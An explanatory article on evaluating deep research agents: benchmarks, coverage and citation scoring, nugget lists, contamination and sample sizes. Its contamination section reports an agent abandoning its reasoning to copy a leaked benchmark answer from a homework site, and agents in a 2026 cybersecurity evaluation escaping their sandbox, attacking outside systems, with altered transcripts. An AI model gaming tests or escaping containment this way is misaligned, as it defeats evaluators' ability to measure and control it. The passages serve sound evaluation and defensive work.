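# How to evaluate deep research agents: coverage, citations and comparison with a fixed number of search rounds

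## What a deep research agent does and what can be measured

A deep research agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that answers a question by searching many times, reading the results and writing an answer with citations. People use these agents for literature reviews, market analyses and similar work that once took a day or more with a search engine. Evaluators want to know how good the answers are and whether the repeated searching was worth the cost.

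*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces how the design grew out of simpler products. Early AI search tools such as Perplexity expanded the user's query, retrieved some pages and wrote an answer, always in that order. Google released the first product called Deep Research, which repeated the search over several turns, but its engineers still scripted the order of the steps. OpenAI then trained a model to plan the whole search by itself.

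These agents are now very good at finding obscure facts. On BrowseComp, a benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring method) built from information that is hard to find on the open web, a team of ten copies of Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and the Chinese company Moonshot all offer deep research products. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) judges the agents to be "a new dominant interface" between users and information.

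### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks why the Larkfield Bridge (an invented example) closed, what the repair will cost, who is paying and when the bridge will reopen. The agent first writes a query, perhaps "Larkfield Bridge closure", and sends it to a retriever, which returns documents for a query. On the open web, the retriever is a search engine. Each query sent to it is one search call. The search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. The agent opens two of them, an inspection report and a newspaper article. The report attributes the closure to corroded cables and mentions in passing that the repair falls under the Crossings Fund, which the user's question did not name.

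That name changes what the agent searches for next. It sends two queries at the same time, one about the fund and one about the reopening date, and reads both sets of results. A search round is a step in which the agent sends one or more queries and reads the results before deciding what to do next, so this is one round with two search calls. Most of the results concern traffic diversions. The agent rewords its queries over four more rounds and finds the fund's list of awards in the sixth round, but it never finds a reopening date. It then stops searching and writes its answer, with a citation after each sentence.

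*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loop to three actions: search, fetch (open a page) and stop. At each step *t*, the agent picks one based on its history, written *h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁), where *q* is the question, the *o*'s are everything the tools have returned so far and the *a*'s are the actions already taken. In a long run, the history can outgrow what a model can read at once, so Anthropic's setup for BrowseComp compressed it when it reached 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

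The trajectory is the full record of a run, including its queries, results, reasoning and answer. An evaluator should keep it, because the final answer shows little about how the agent reached it. Yu and colleagues found that agents sometimes stop before they have the evidence they need, or rely on snippets without opening the pages they come from. Agents also overlook useful evidence in their results. Some failures are unrelated to the agent's judgement, such as when a website blocks automated visitors. An agent can also reach a correct answer through a bad process, so a high answer score doesn't show that the process was sound.

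Papers measure the amount of searching in different units. Chen and colleagues report that a single run often requires hundreds of searches. The agent prompt printed in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) allows six "research iterations" unless the user sets another limit. It requires at least one tool use in each, so six iterations could include six search calls or sixty. The agent may also finish before reaching the limit, whereas a fixed-round baseline makes the same agent search for a set number of rounds and then answer.

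The older and still common alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches once using the question, adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, and has the model answer from them. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes the standard RAG workflow as fixed and the deep research workflow as flexible. On the bridge question, a single retrieval would probably find the inspection report but miss the award list, because only someone who had read the report would know to search for the Crossings Fund. Splitting the question into four queries at the start does not solve this because, as Shi and colleagues point out, queries written in one pass cannot draw on one another's results. RAG is cheaper, though, and may be enough when the answer is on one easily found page.

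### Short answers and long reports

The question "In which month did the Larkfield Bridge close?" has one right answer. The evaluator writes it in a key beforehand, and grading means deciding whether the agent's answer matches it. BrowseComp works this way. Even here Anthropic used a language model to do the matching, presumably because a program that compares text character by character would reject "March of 2024" if the key had "03/2024".

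Some tasks ask for a complete list instead of one fact, but they still have an answer key. DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of 900 such questions, scores answers by F1, which drops when the agent omits correct items or adds wrong ones.

Two engineers asked whether a council should repair or replace a bridge could write excellent reports that share half their content and reach opposite recommendations. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research reports, starts from the premise that open-ended questions like this have many valid reports, and that a single reference answer (one prepared in advance for comparison) rarely captures all the relevant knowledge. DeepResearch Bench, DRBench and DRBench Pro are three separate benchmarks, so it helps to check which one a paper means when it uses an abbreviation.

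Benchmarks usually have a grader score the report against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and workplace research tasks, lists several other benchmarks that use rubrics, including DeepResearch Bench, ResearchRubrics and DRACO. DRACO, from Perplexity, has 100 tasks derived from real user queries. Experts wrote its rubrics, which cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citation quality. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into one score. Two quite different reports can both score well against a rubric, but the score depends on which criteria the experts thought to include.

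A good result on one kind of task is weak evidence about the other. An agent that scores above 90% on BrowseComp can clearly find information, but Yu and colleagues list a separate set of failures for report tasks. The agent may trust the first source it finds and ignore a conflicting one, fill gaps in its evidence from the model's memory, or drift from the user's question. None of these would lower its score much on a question about a date. Sang and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where developers find it hard to define a reward for research reports because people judge them on qualities like insight and critical analysis.

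### Four measurements of one answer

The agent wrote: "The Larkfield Bridge closed in March 2024 after inspectors found corrosion in its cables. The repair will cost £40 million. The Crossings Fund is paying half." The table compares each sentence with the page it cites and with the facts.

| Sentence | Page cited | What that page contains | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed in March 2024 because of corroded cables | Inspection report | The same month and cause | March 2024, corroded cables |
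| Repair will cost £40 million | Newspaper article from 2024 | An estimate of £40 million | The council raised the figure to £62 million in 2025 |
| Crossings Fund is paying half | Council page on traffic diversions | Nothing about funding | The fund is paying half |

Coverage is the share of the points needed in a good answer that the agent's answer includes. The user asked for a cause, a repair cost, a funder and a reopening date, and the agent gave all but the date, so coverage is three out of four. That score assumes the evaluator's list only requires the answer to give a repair cost. If the list requires "the repair will cost £62 million" and the agent gave a different figure, coverage is two out of four. Evaluators have to decide how specific each point is before grading starts.

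Citation support measures whether the cited page contains the information in the sentence that cites it. The closure and cost sentences pass this test and the funding sentence fails. Factual correctness measures whether a claim is true, whatever its citation. A claim is one statement that someone can check on its own, so the closure sentence contains two, a month and a cause, and both are true. The closure and funding sentences pass this test. The cost sentence fails because its £40 million figure is wrong, and it would mislead a reader even though the cited page gives that figure. Two of the three sentences pass each test, but a different sentence fails each one, and the two failures need different repairs.

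Published measures do not always distinguish between these. Yu and colleagues include "factual grounding" among their criteria for reports and write it as *G*(*r*, *D*), a function of the report *r* and the pool *D* of documents the agent collected. It does not check the report against anything outside the pool. The £40 million sentence would score well because the newspaper article is in *D*.

The last thing to measure is whether the searching was worthwhile, which the answer's text doesn't show. The trajectory shows that the agent had the inspection report and the newspaper article after one round. The other five rounds added only the sentence about funding. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how much the user cared about funding and on what the same agent would have written had it stopped after round one. The evaluator can find out what it would have written only by running it again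 under a tighter limit.

OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many developers' models, gave four models search budgets of 1, 5 and 25 turns on BrowseComp. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns and Perplexity's search engine, reached 89.0%. Anthropic plotted accuracy against average cost per question as it raised the token budget from one million to ten million. Time matters as well as money. Anthropic's ten-agent team scored 3.1 points higher than the best single agent and finished 5.9 times faster than a single agent with the ten-million-token budget, but it used more tokens and cost more. A user in a hurry might therefore choose the team, while a user on a budget might choose a single agent.

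Small changes to the bridge run move the four results separately:

- If the agent adds a sentence with the correct reopening date and a sound citation, coverage improves, but the cost is still wrong.
- If it cites the fund's award list for the funding sentence, citation support improves although the wording stays the same.
- If it changes £40 million to £62 million and keeps the newspaper citation, the sentence becomes true and loses its support.
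- If the award list had turned up in round two and the agent had stopped there, the same three sentences would have taken a third as many rounds.

### Who does the scoring

A grader is the person or model that scores an answer. For a handful of answers, an evaluator should use an expert with time to open every cited page, but larger evaluations need too many gradings for that. DRACO's protocol calls for five independent gradings of every response, so testing one configuration of one agent on its 100 tasks takes 500 gradings, each against a whole rubric. Anthropic repeated this at several levels of reasoning effort. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a similar problem with the human-labelled collections it uses. Each took experts substantial effort to cover a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can produce in seconds. The grader is therefore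 usually another language model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeats a warning from DRACO's makers that changing the grader model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the agents stays the same. A DRACO score of 70 from one grader and a score of 60 from another therefore don't show which agent is better.

Graders often don't see the pages that the agent read, partly because of how people build them. General-purpose graders, as Kumar and colleagues describe them, receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer. Checks designed for retrieval systems do include the retrieved passages, but the standard templates leave out much of the other material the system had. Sometimes the evaluator leaves material out deliberately. Anthropic told its agent to write the finished report to a file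 and graded only that file, to separate the report from the raw tool output, whereas DRACO's original protocol grades the whole transcript. Grading only the file is reasonable for judging the report's quality, since the report is what the user receives. Length is probably another reason. Anthropic allowed up to a million tokens per run, and having a grader read all of that five times would add a lot to the cost.

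A blind grader, which doesn't receive the source material, could still see that the bridge answer omits the reopening date. It couldn't tell that the funding sentence cites a page about traffic diversions, and it would catch the £40 million error only if it already had the newer figure. An informed grader, which also receives the pages the agent read, would catch the bad citation but would probably accept the £40 million, because the newspaper article gives the same figure.

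## Choosing the questions, the collection to search and the number of runs

Most evaluators take their questions from a published benchmark, because good questions are slow to write. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) took over 1,500 hours of human labour for 100 tasks. The best-known benchmarks got their questions in different ways, each of which leaves something untested.

### Where the questions come from

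BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. For each one, the question writer picked an obscure fact and assembled clues that lead to it. One question asks for the name of a school, and its clues include a three-day event the school held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony it held in 2003. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers checked that another person couldn't answer each question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't answer it.

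This makes BrowseComp a good test of persistence, but hardly anyone asks such riddles at work, and a high score is weak evidence that an agent writes good reports. Because the question writers threw out every question that someone could answer quickly, extra search rounds will probably help more on BrowseComp than on the questions users actually send. This affects any comparison between a fixed-round baseline and open-ended search, where the agent decides when to stop.

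For *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts in 22 fields wrote 100 PhD-level tasks, each calling for a full report. (Deep Research Bench, spelled as three words, is a separate set of 89 questions.) Expert tasks test whether an agent can cover a subject and organise it, but Wang and colleagues criticise them for often omitting the audience, format or scope. If a task asks how cities pay for bridge repairs, one agent might write for engineers and another for councillors. A rubric that assumes councillors would mark the first report down for guessing the wrong reader, even if the research was excellent.

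Perplexity built the 100 tasks in *DRACO* (2026) from a sample of 1,000 difficult English requests that users made in September and October 2025. A request counted as difficult if the user gave the answer a thumbs-down or seemed unhappy afterwards. A language model removed personal details and then expanded the requests, for example by adding a professional role for the user, a longer period or more countries. In one case, a string of keywords about industrial automation became a four-part assignment on Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with a list of preferred sources. A filter kept only tasks with clear criteria for success, and the final 100 match the mix of subjects on Perplexity.

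The subjects therefore come from real users, but much of the wording doesn't, and *DRACO* acknowledges that the rewriting may over-specify the tasks. All the tasks are in English, and the agent can't ask the user a clarifying question. Perplexity's role is also a concern because its own product came first in the results. When that product scored above 90% on a task, the experts went back over the rubric, as they did for about 45% of tasks, and this held its score down. But the tasks were rewritten to resemble requests that the product had handled well, which may have raised its score. Readers can't tell from the published scores which effect is larger.

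For LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues first surveyed people about what they would ask a deep research agent. Experts drafted questions based on the responses, then tightened the wording using clarifying questions from two deep research products. Some tasks contain a placeholder that the evaluator replaces with the date of the test, so a task on the history of art "up to the present" needs newer sources every year. The benchmark is live only in this sense, since the 100 tasks stay the same. Because the date changes, no fixed answer key can stay correct. For a question about the US market for AI services, the checklist covers whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025, but not whether the figures are right.

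### Questions the model can answer from memory

An agent can score well on a search benchmark by remembering the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, one of six models tested without search tools, still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When researchers left the search tool on but deleted every document that supported the answer, MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, so it did worse with a search tool that couldn't find the evidence than with no search tool. The trajectories suggest this happened because more than half of the agents' queries started from the model's own guesses, which the agents then tried to confirm.

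The same researchers wrote 335 new questions around facts from the previous 90 days, leaving out famous events. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp. The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 by 17 points on BrowseComp but lost to it by 4 points on the new questions. A 4-point gap on 335 questions could be due to chance, but the loss of a 17-point lead probably isn't.

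New questions become less useful as models are trained on later data, though. The facts in LiveBrowseComp were recent when it came out in May 2026, but models trained since then may know them. A cheaper check, which works with any set of questions, is to run each agent without search and report that score beside the main one. Models tend to answer the questions they already know correctly with both open-ended search and the fixed-round baseline, so those questions add to the cost of the evaluation without helping to distinguish the two.

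### The live web or a fixed collection

Two agents that search the live web in different months are searching different collections. Pages disappear, search engines change their rankings, and somebody may publish the answer between the two tests. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 saved web documents for 830 BrowseComp questions. Every agent searches the same documents, so an evaluator can replace one retriever with another and attribute the change in score to the replacement.

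BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no list of supporting pages, so the researchers gave both to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find a page for each clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 found nothing usable and another 137 because at least one page wouldn't download. For the remaining 1,005, student annotators marked the passage that supported each clue and decided whether the pages together were enough to answer the whole question. If they weren't, the student had to search for better ones for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours, and 830 questions remained at the end.

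The students' labels are the benchmark's relevance judgments, which record which documents bear on which question. On average, a question has 6.1 "evidence documents", which together support the answer, and 2.9 of these are "gold documents", which contain the answer itself. Other papers use "gold evidence" for everything needed to derive the answer, so their figures may not be comparable. To collect the distractors that make up the rest of the collection, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven smaller ones and saved the pages that Google returned for them. To check the labels, they gave GPT-4.1 only the labelled documents for each question. It answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient for the rest.

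Using a small, fixed collection makes the test less realistic. The 436 dropped questions may well include many of the hardest, since o3 or the students often couldn't find the evidence for them. Nearly every document was included because it relates to one of the questions, whereas most of the web is unrelated to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding general web pages until the collection held 9,771,311 documents, nearly 100 times the original number (they write 10 times). With a retriever that matches documents by meaning, the Qwen3-32B agent's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. With BM25, a classic formula for matching keywords, it rose from 3.49% to 5.42%. They concluded that the small collection ranks retrievers correctly. The ranking was the same in both collections, but the gap between the two retrievers shrank from about 7 points to under 2. This agent also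 made only about one search per question, so the results might differ for an agent that makes 20.

Much larger fixed collections now exist. *CORE* (2026) reports tests with BrowseComp-Plus questions on 553 million documents from a web collection built independently of the benchmark. This version keeps a question only if the collection supports every step of the reasoning. The paper also reports tests with 232 questions derived from BrowseComp on six million Wikipedia articles. Both versions avoid the objection that the documents were chosen to fit the questions.

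Even when the documents are frozen, scores can change with the grader and the retriever's settings. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) regraded the BrowseComp-Plus team's released answers with a different grader model, and the scores rose by 1.5 to 3 points. They also found that tuning BM25's settings improved accuracy by 18.0% over the defaults. An evaluator therefore needs to record the retriever's settings and the exact grader along with the collection.

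The most direct evidence on whether skill at searching saved pages carries over to the live web comes from DR Tulu 2, whose first author, Zijian Chen, also led BrowseComp-Plus. DR Tulu 2 trained a small model once with live search and once with simulated search over saved pages, then tested both versions on the live web. Average accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after live training and 38.2% after simulated training. Simulation cut the search bill from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time in each run from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

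These results concern training, and both tests took place on the live web, so they don't show whether a score measured on saved pages would match one measured live. The researchers predicted the queries an agent would send and saved the pages those queries returned. Training on these pages worked better than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

A fixed collection is usually better for comparing two versions of one agent, including open-ended search against a fixed-round baseline. It can't show how an agent handles this week's news, blocked websites or the junk that a real search engine returns. To support claims about what users will get, an evaluator should also run a smaller sample on the live web and save every page the agent receives so that others can check the result.

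### Answers that leak onto the web

Researchers publish benchmark questions and answers on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and copies spread to papers, forums and exam-preparation sites. An agent with live search can find them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, observed this on six sets of medical questions. In one run, the Tongyi Deep Research agent was reasoning through a question when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework site, that gave the answer. It dropped its own reasoning and used the leaked answer.

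The researchers recorded when a search returned a link to a likely benchmark site, when a page contained the question without the answer, and when a page contained both. Only pages with both the question and the answer reliably helped. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the agent's answers were right 8% of the time when it found such a page and 90% one turn later. On MedMCQA, an older set from Indian entrance exams, it found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions.

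It is harder to tell how much this inflates a final score. The paper reports up to 4%, which matches its results on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions where no likely benchmark site turned up. But it found an explicit answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, which can account for 2 points at most. The rest of the gap may only reflect which questions were harder. On MedMCQA, the agent scored lower on the full set (87.3%) than on the questions without such sites (90.2%). Hard questions probably lead to more searching, which gives the agent more chances to hit a benchmark site.

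Frequent leakage can also have little effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leakage could have added very little to its score.

Anthropic got a cleaner estimate by rerunning the affected questions when it corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. An improved detector had flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent BrowseComp run. Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266. For the best single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged solutions as wrong instead of rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

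Blocklists stop only the pages someone knows about. Restricting the agent to trusted sources helps in some cases. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions were written from PubMed articles. Whether finding the source article counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test, since on BrowseComp finding the source is the whole task.

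*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the remedy that each one defeats. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from seeing them in training, but the model may still have read the documents behind them, learned how a predicted event turned out, or practised on thousands of questions with the same template. It may also find the answer during the test. That kind of leak depends on how each run is done, so the benchmark's makers can't rule it out for everyone else. The main control is to cut off the network, which for a search agent means using a fixed collection. Angulo and colleagues also call for someone to review the transcripts. They reject prompts that tell the model not to look for answers, because these work only if the model obeys.

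Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and attacked outside systems, and Angulo and colleagues note that the transcripts had been altered. Accounts differ on whether the attack reached an answer key.

Leakage can also distort a comparison between two search policies. An agent that searches 40 times has more chances to find an answer key than the same agent limited to three rounds, so leaks tend to favour open-ended search. The evaluator can search both sets of trajectories for the benchmark's name and the text of the questions, rerun the flagged questions with the leaking pages blocked, and report the scores before and after.

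### More questions, more runs or repeated answers

Running a deep research agent on a benchmark is expensive. Hsu and colleagues cite a cost of $1,000 to $2,000 for one GPT-5.2 experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, although their own setups cost between $29 and $292. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses only 120 BrowseComp questions because academic labs would struggle to pay for the full set.

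Extra money can buy more questions. It can also buy more runs, in which the agent starts the same question again with new searches, or repeated answers, in which the model writes its answer several times from the evidence it collected in one run. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, use this formula for the variance of a measured difference between two search policies:

V(*Q*, *T*, *R*) ≈ σ²_Q / *Q* + σ²_T / (*Q* × *T*) + σ²_R / (*Q* × *T* × *R*)

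*Q* is the number of questions, *T* the number of runs per question and *R* the number of answers per run. The three σ² terms measure how much the difference varies between questions, between runs on one question, and between answers written from the same evidence. The square root of V is the standard error, roughly how far the measured difference is likely to be from the true one.

Every term is divided by *Q*, so doubling the questions halves the whole variance. Doubling the runs leaves the first term unchanged, and doubling the answers reduces only the last term. However, a new question takes more compute than a repeated answer because the agent has to search again.

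In October 2026, Ning and colleagues measured the trade-off on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They compared a policy that writes four queries before seeing any results with one that reads the results of each query before writing the next. Three designs each used about 34 million tokens:

| Design | Questions | Runs per question | Answers per run | Distinct searches | Standard error (F1 points) |
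|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 446 | 2 | 1 | 5,435 | 1.03 |
| More runs | 298 | 3 | 1 | 5,041 | 1.18 |
| Repeated answers | 174 | 2 | 5 | 2,128 | 1.54 |

Using more questions gave a standard error 33% lower than five repeated answers did and 12.6% lower than three runs did. Reading before each query had a measured advantage of 1.66 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 3.65, so even 446 questions weren't enough to establish that the advantage was real.

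The ranking is less certain when the budget is measured in money instead of tokens. At search prices of up to $1 per 1,000 requests, adding questions still beat adding runs, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it also beat repeating answers, which needs fewer than half as many searches. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero reduced how often repeated answers disagreed from 14.3% to 3.4%, but barely changed the standard error.

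These results come from one family of models, short answers and four queries per run. A deep research agent that makes hundreds of searches has more chances to take a different path each time, so variation between runs could be larger and a second or third run more useful. Two runs per question aren't enough to measure that variation. On 48 questions, Ning and colleagues estimated that it made up 16.5% of the total variation when they used two runs per question and 55.0% when they used five.

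Error bars on published scores often leave out most of this uncertainty. *DRACO* gives Perplexity's best system a score of 70.5 ± 0.3, but the 0.3 is the spread across five gradings of the same reports. A new set of 100 tasks, or a second run on the same tasks, could change the score by much more.

### How many questions a paired comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs open-ended search and the fixed-round baseline once each on the same questions. Only open-ended search is right on 10% of them, and only the baseline is right on 6%. On the other 84%, both are right or both are wrong. Open-ended search is therefore 4 percentage points more accurate than the baseline.

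The evaluator can find the standard error by scoring each question +1 if only open-ended search is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. These scores average 0.04 and have a variance of 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.1584, so their standard deviation is 0.398. With 175 questions, the standard error is 0.398 / √175 = 0.030, or 3 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the evaluator can't rule out that the baseline is slightly better.

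To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance threshold, an evaluator needs a standard error no larger than the gain divided by 2.8 (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). That requires (2.8 / 0.04)² × 0.1584 ≈ 776 questions.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 175 | 3.0 | 26% |
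| 335 (LiveBrowseComp) | 2.2 | 45% |
| 780 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 830 (BrowseComp-Plus) | 1.4 | 83% |
| 1,266 (BrowseComp) | 1.1 | 95% |

Using the same questions for both policies saves a lot of money. Suppose their accuracies are 60% and 56%, and both are right on half of the questions. Testing them on two separate sets would take about 2,400 questions per policy to detect the difference.

Extra runs can partly make up for a shortage of questions. If half of the variance of 0.1584 comes from random variation between runs, running each question three times would reduce the number of questions needed to about 520, but increase the number of runs per policy from 776 to about 1,550. The extra runs are worthwhile mainly when no more questions are available, as with the report benchmarks that have only 100 tasks.

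Rubric scores need a different standard deviation from right-or-wrong answers, because two reports can differ by a few points. If the difference between the two policies' scores on the same task has a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 4-point gain takes about 110 tasks. The evaluator can estimate that standard deviation from a pilot. Ning and colleagues predicted the standard errors of all three designs to within 3.5% by taking the spread from an earlier set of 96 questions and scaling it by the square root of the number of questions.

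## Measuring how much of the needed content an answer covers

To score coverage, the evaluator needs a list of the points a good answer to each question should contain. Checking an answer against the list is fairly easy, and language models do it tolerably well. Writing a good list is harder, and most problems with coverage scores come from flaws in the list.

### Nuggets

The best-studied method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Since 2003, TREC assessors have broken good answers into nuggets. A nugget is a short fact, and an assessor can decide yes or no whether an answer contains it. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, handed the work to language models in a system called AutoNuggetizer, which follows the same steps as the assessors:

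1. Gather the relevant documents. The evaluator pools documents that search systems returned for the question, and people or a model grade their relevance. Every document graded at least "related" goes on to the next step.
2. Extract the nuggets. A model reads the documents and keeps updating one list of facts, each 1 to 12 words long, with no more than 30 on the list.
3. Mark each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. AutoNuggetizer then keeps the 20 most important.
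4. Compare each answer with the list. For every nugget, a model or a person decides whether the answer states it fully, partly or not at all. The comparison is by meaning, so the wording can differ.

The main score is strict vital recall, the fraction of vital nuggets on the list that the answer states fully. "Strict" means a partly stated nugget counts as zero.

TREC's 2025 track for retrieval-augmented generation used longer questions, called narratives. Narrative 14 is from someone interested in how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and in how equipment, training and mindset change athletes and the popularity of different sports. Two OpenAI models split it into simpler sub-topics and human annotators corrected the result, which has nine. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)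 Track*, use five nuggets to show how the scoring works for one answer:

| Nugget | Label | Sub-topic | Stated in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation | Fully |
| The Olympics and World Cup foster national pride | Vital | Cultural influence | Partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business influences | Partly |
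| Sport builds social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Societal impact | Fully |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | Business influences | No |

The answer fully states one of the three vital nuggets and partly states the other two, so its strict vital recall is 33%. If partly stated nuggets earned half a point, its vital recall would be 67%.

Sub-topic coverage (TREC calls it sub-narrative coverage) is the share of sub-topics for which the answer fully states at least one nugget, vital or okay. The table has four sub-topics, and the answer covers two of them, pay and societal impact, so it scores 2/4, or 50%. Business is uncovered because the answer states one of its two nuggets only partly and omits the other. Five more sub-topics, such as inclusion and training, have no nuggets in this example. Counting them as uncovered would lower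 the score to 2/9, or 22%, so an evaluator should report which sub-topics are in the denominator.

Sub-topic coverage is the more lenient score because one full nugget is enough to cover a sub-topic. In the results NIST's assessors graded by hand, the best system had a strict vital recall of 39% and a sub-topic coverage of 70%. Those results cover 22 of the 105 narratives, and answers were limited to 400 words. Deep research reports are often ten times that length.

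### How well automatic scores match human ones

Pradeep and colleagues tested AutoNuggetizer on 45 sets of answers from the 2024 track, which had shorter questions. They ranked the systems once by fully automatic scores and once by scores from NIST's assessors, who had edited the nuggets and then matched them to the answers by hand. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1.

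When each system's scores were averaged over 36 questions, τ was 0.887, so the two rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs. On single questions, the average τ was 0.490, or agreement on about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the model only matched answers to nuggets that assessors had edited, the single-question average rose to 0.662, or about 83% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues saw a similar pattern in strict vital recall in 2025, when the fully automatic scores differed most from the assessors' scores.

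An evaluator can use automatic coverage scores to decide which of two search policies is better over a few hundred questions, but they are a poor way to find out why an agent did badly on a single question.

The agreement may also be slightly overstated, because assessors who edited a model's draft nuggets may have been influenced by them. On 20 other questions, where the assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, τ for whole systems was 0.727. Part of the drop comes from having fewer questions, since τ on a 20-question subset of the edited lists was 0.826. The draft's influence on the assessors could explain the rest.

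As with DRACO, scores from different graders aren't comparable, even where the rankings agree. In 2024, the model marked 27.2% of the edited nuggets as fully stated, while the assessors marked 35.6%. But in 2025, all 20 systems that the assessors graded by hand scored 3 to 16 points higher on strict vital recall when a newer model matched the same nuggets.

The time human work takes is another reason to split the job this way. A NIST assessor took about an hour per question to edit a model's draft of the nuggets, and about two and a half hours to write them from scratch. For 100 questions, that is about 100 or 250 hours, but assessors do this work only once. Matching has to be repeated for every new answer, so it makes sense to give it to the model.

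### Facts missing from the list and facts that have changed

A nugget list can contain only information from the documents used to build it. If none of the systems in the pool had found the Crossings Fund's list of awards for the Larkfield Bridge, the nugget list would include nothing about funding, and an agent that did find the awards would get no credit for it.

The source of the list of required facts can decide a comparison between open-ended search and a fixed-round baseline. If the evaluator builds the list from what the baseline found in three rounds, an answer gets no credit for facts first found in round ten. If the list comes only from the open-ended runs, it favours open-ended search. The evaluator should pool the documents from both, and preferably add some from a system that is not in the test. Another option is to let the grader run its own searches to build the list.

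It also helps to read some of the low-scoring answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) recommends checking that low-ranked systems really omitted useful information, since they may have included good content that the list overlooked.

Two nugget lists based on the same documents can give one answer very different scores. Pradeep and colleagues print five nuggets from an automatic list and five from an edited one for a question about African rulers' part in the slave trade. A GPT-4o answer fully states two of the four vital nuggets in the automatic sample, so its strict vital recall is 50%. The edited sample has only one vital nugget, which the answer states, so its strict vital recall is 100%.

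Lists also go out of date. If a nugget written in 2024 gives the cost of the bridge repair as £40 million, an agent that correctly reported £62 million in 2025 would lose marks. Evaluators should date every list and, before each use, check the nuggets that contain prices, office-holders or anything described as "latest". With a fixed collection of documents, which TREC uses, the list stays consistent with the sources.

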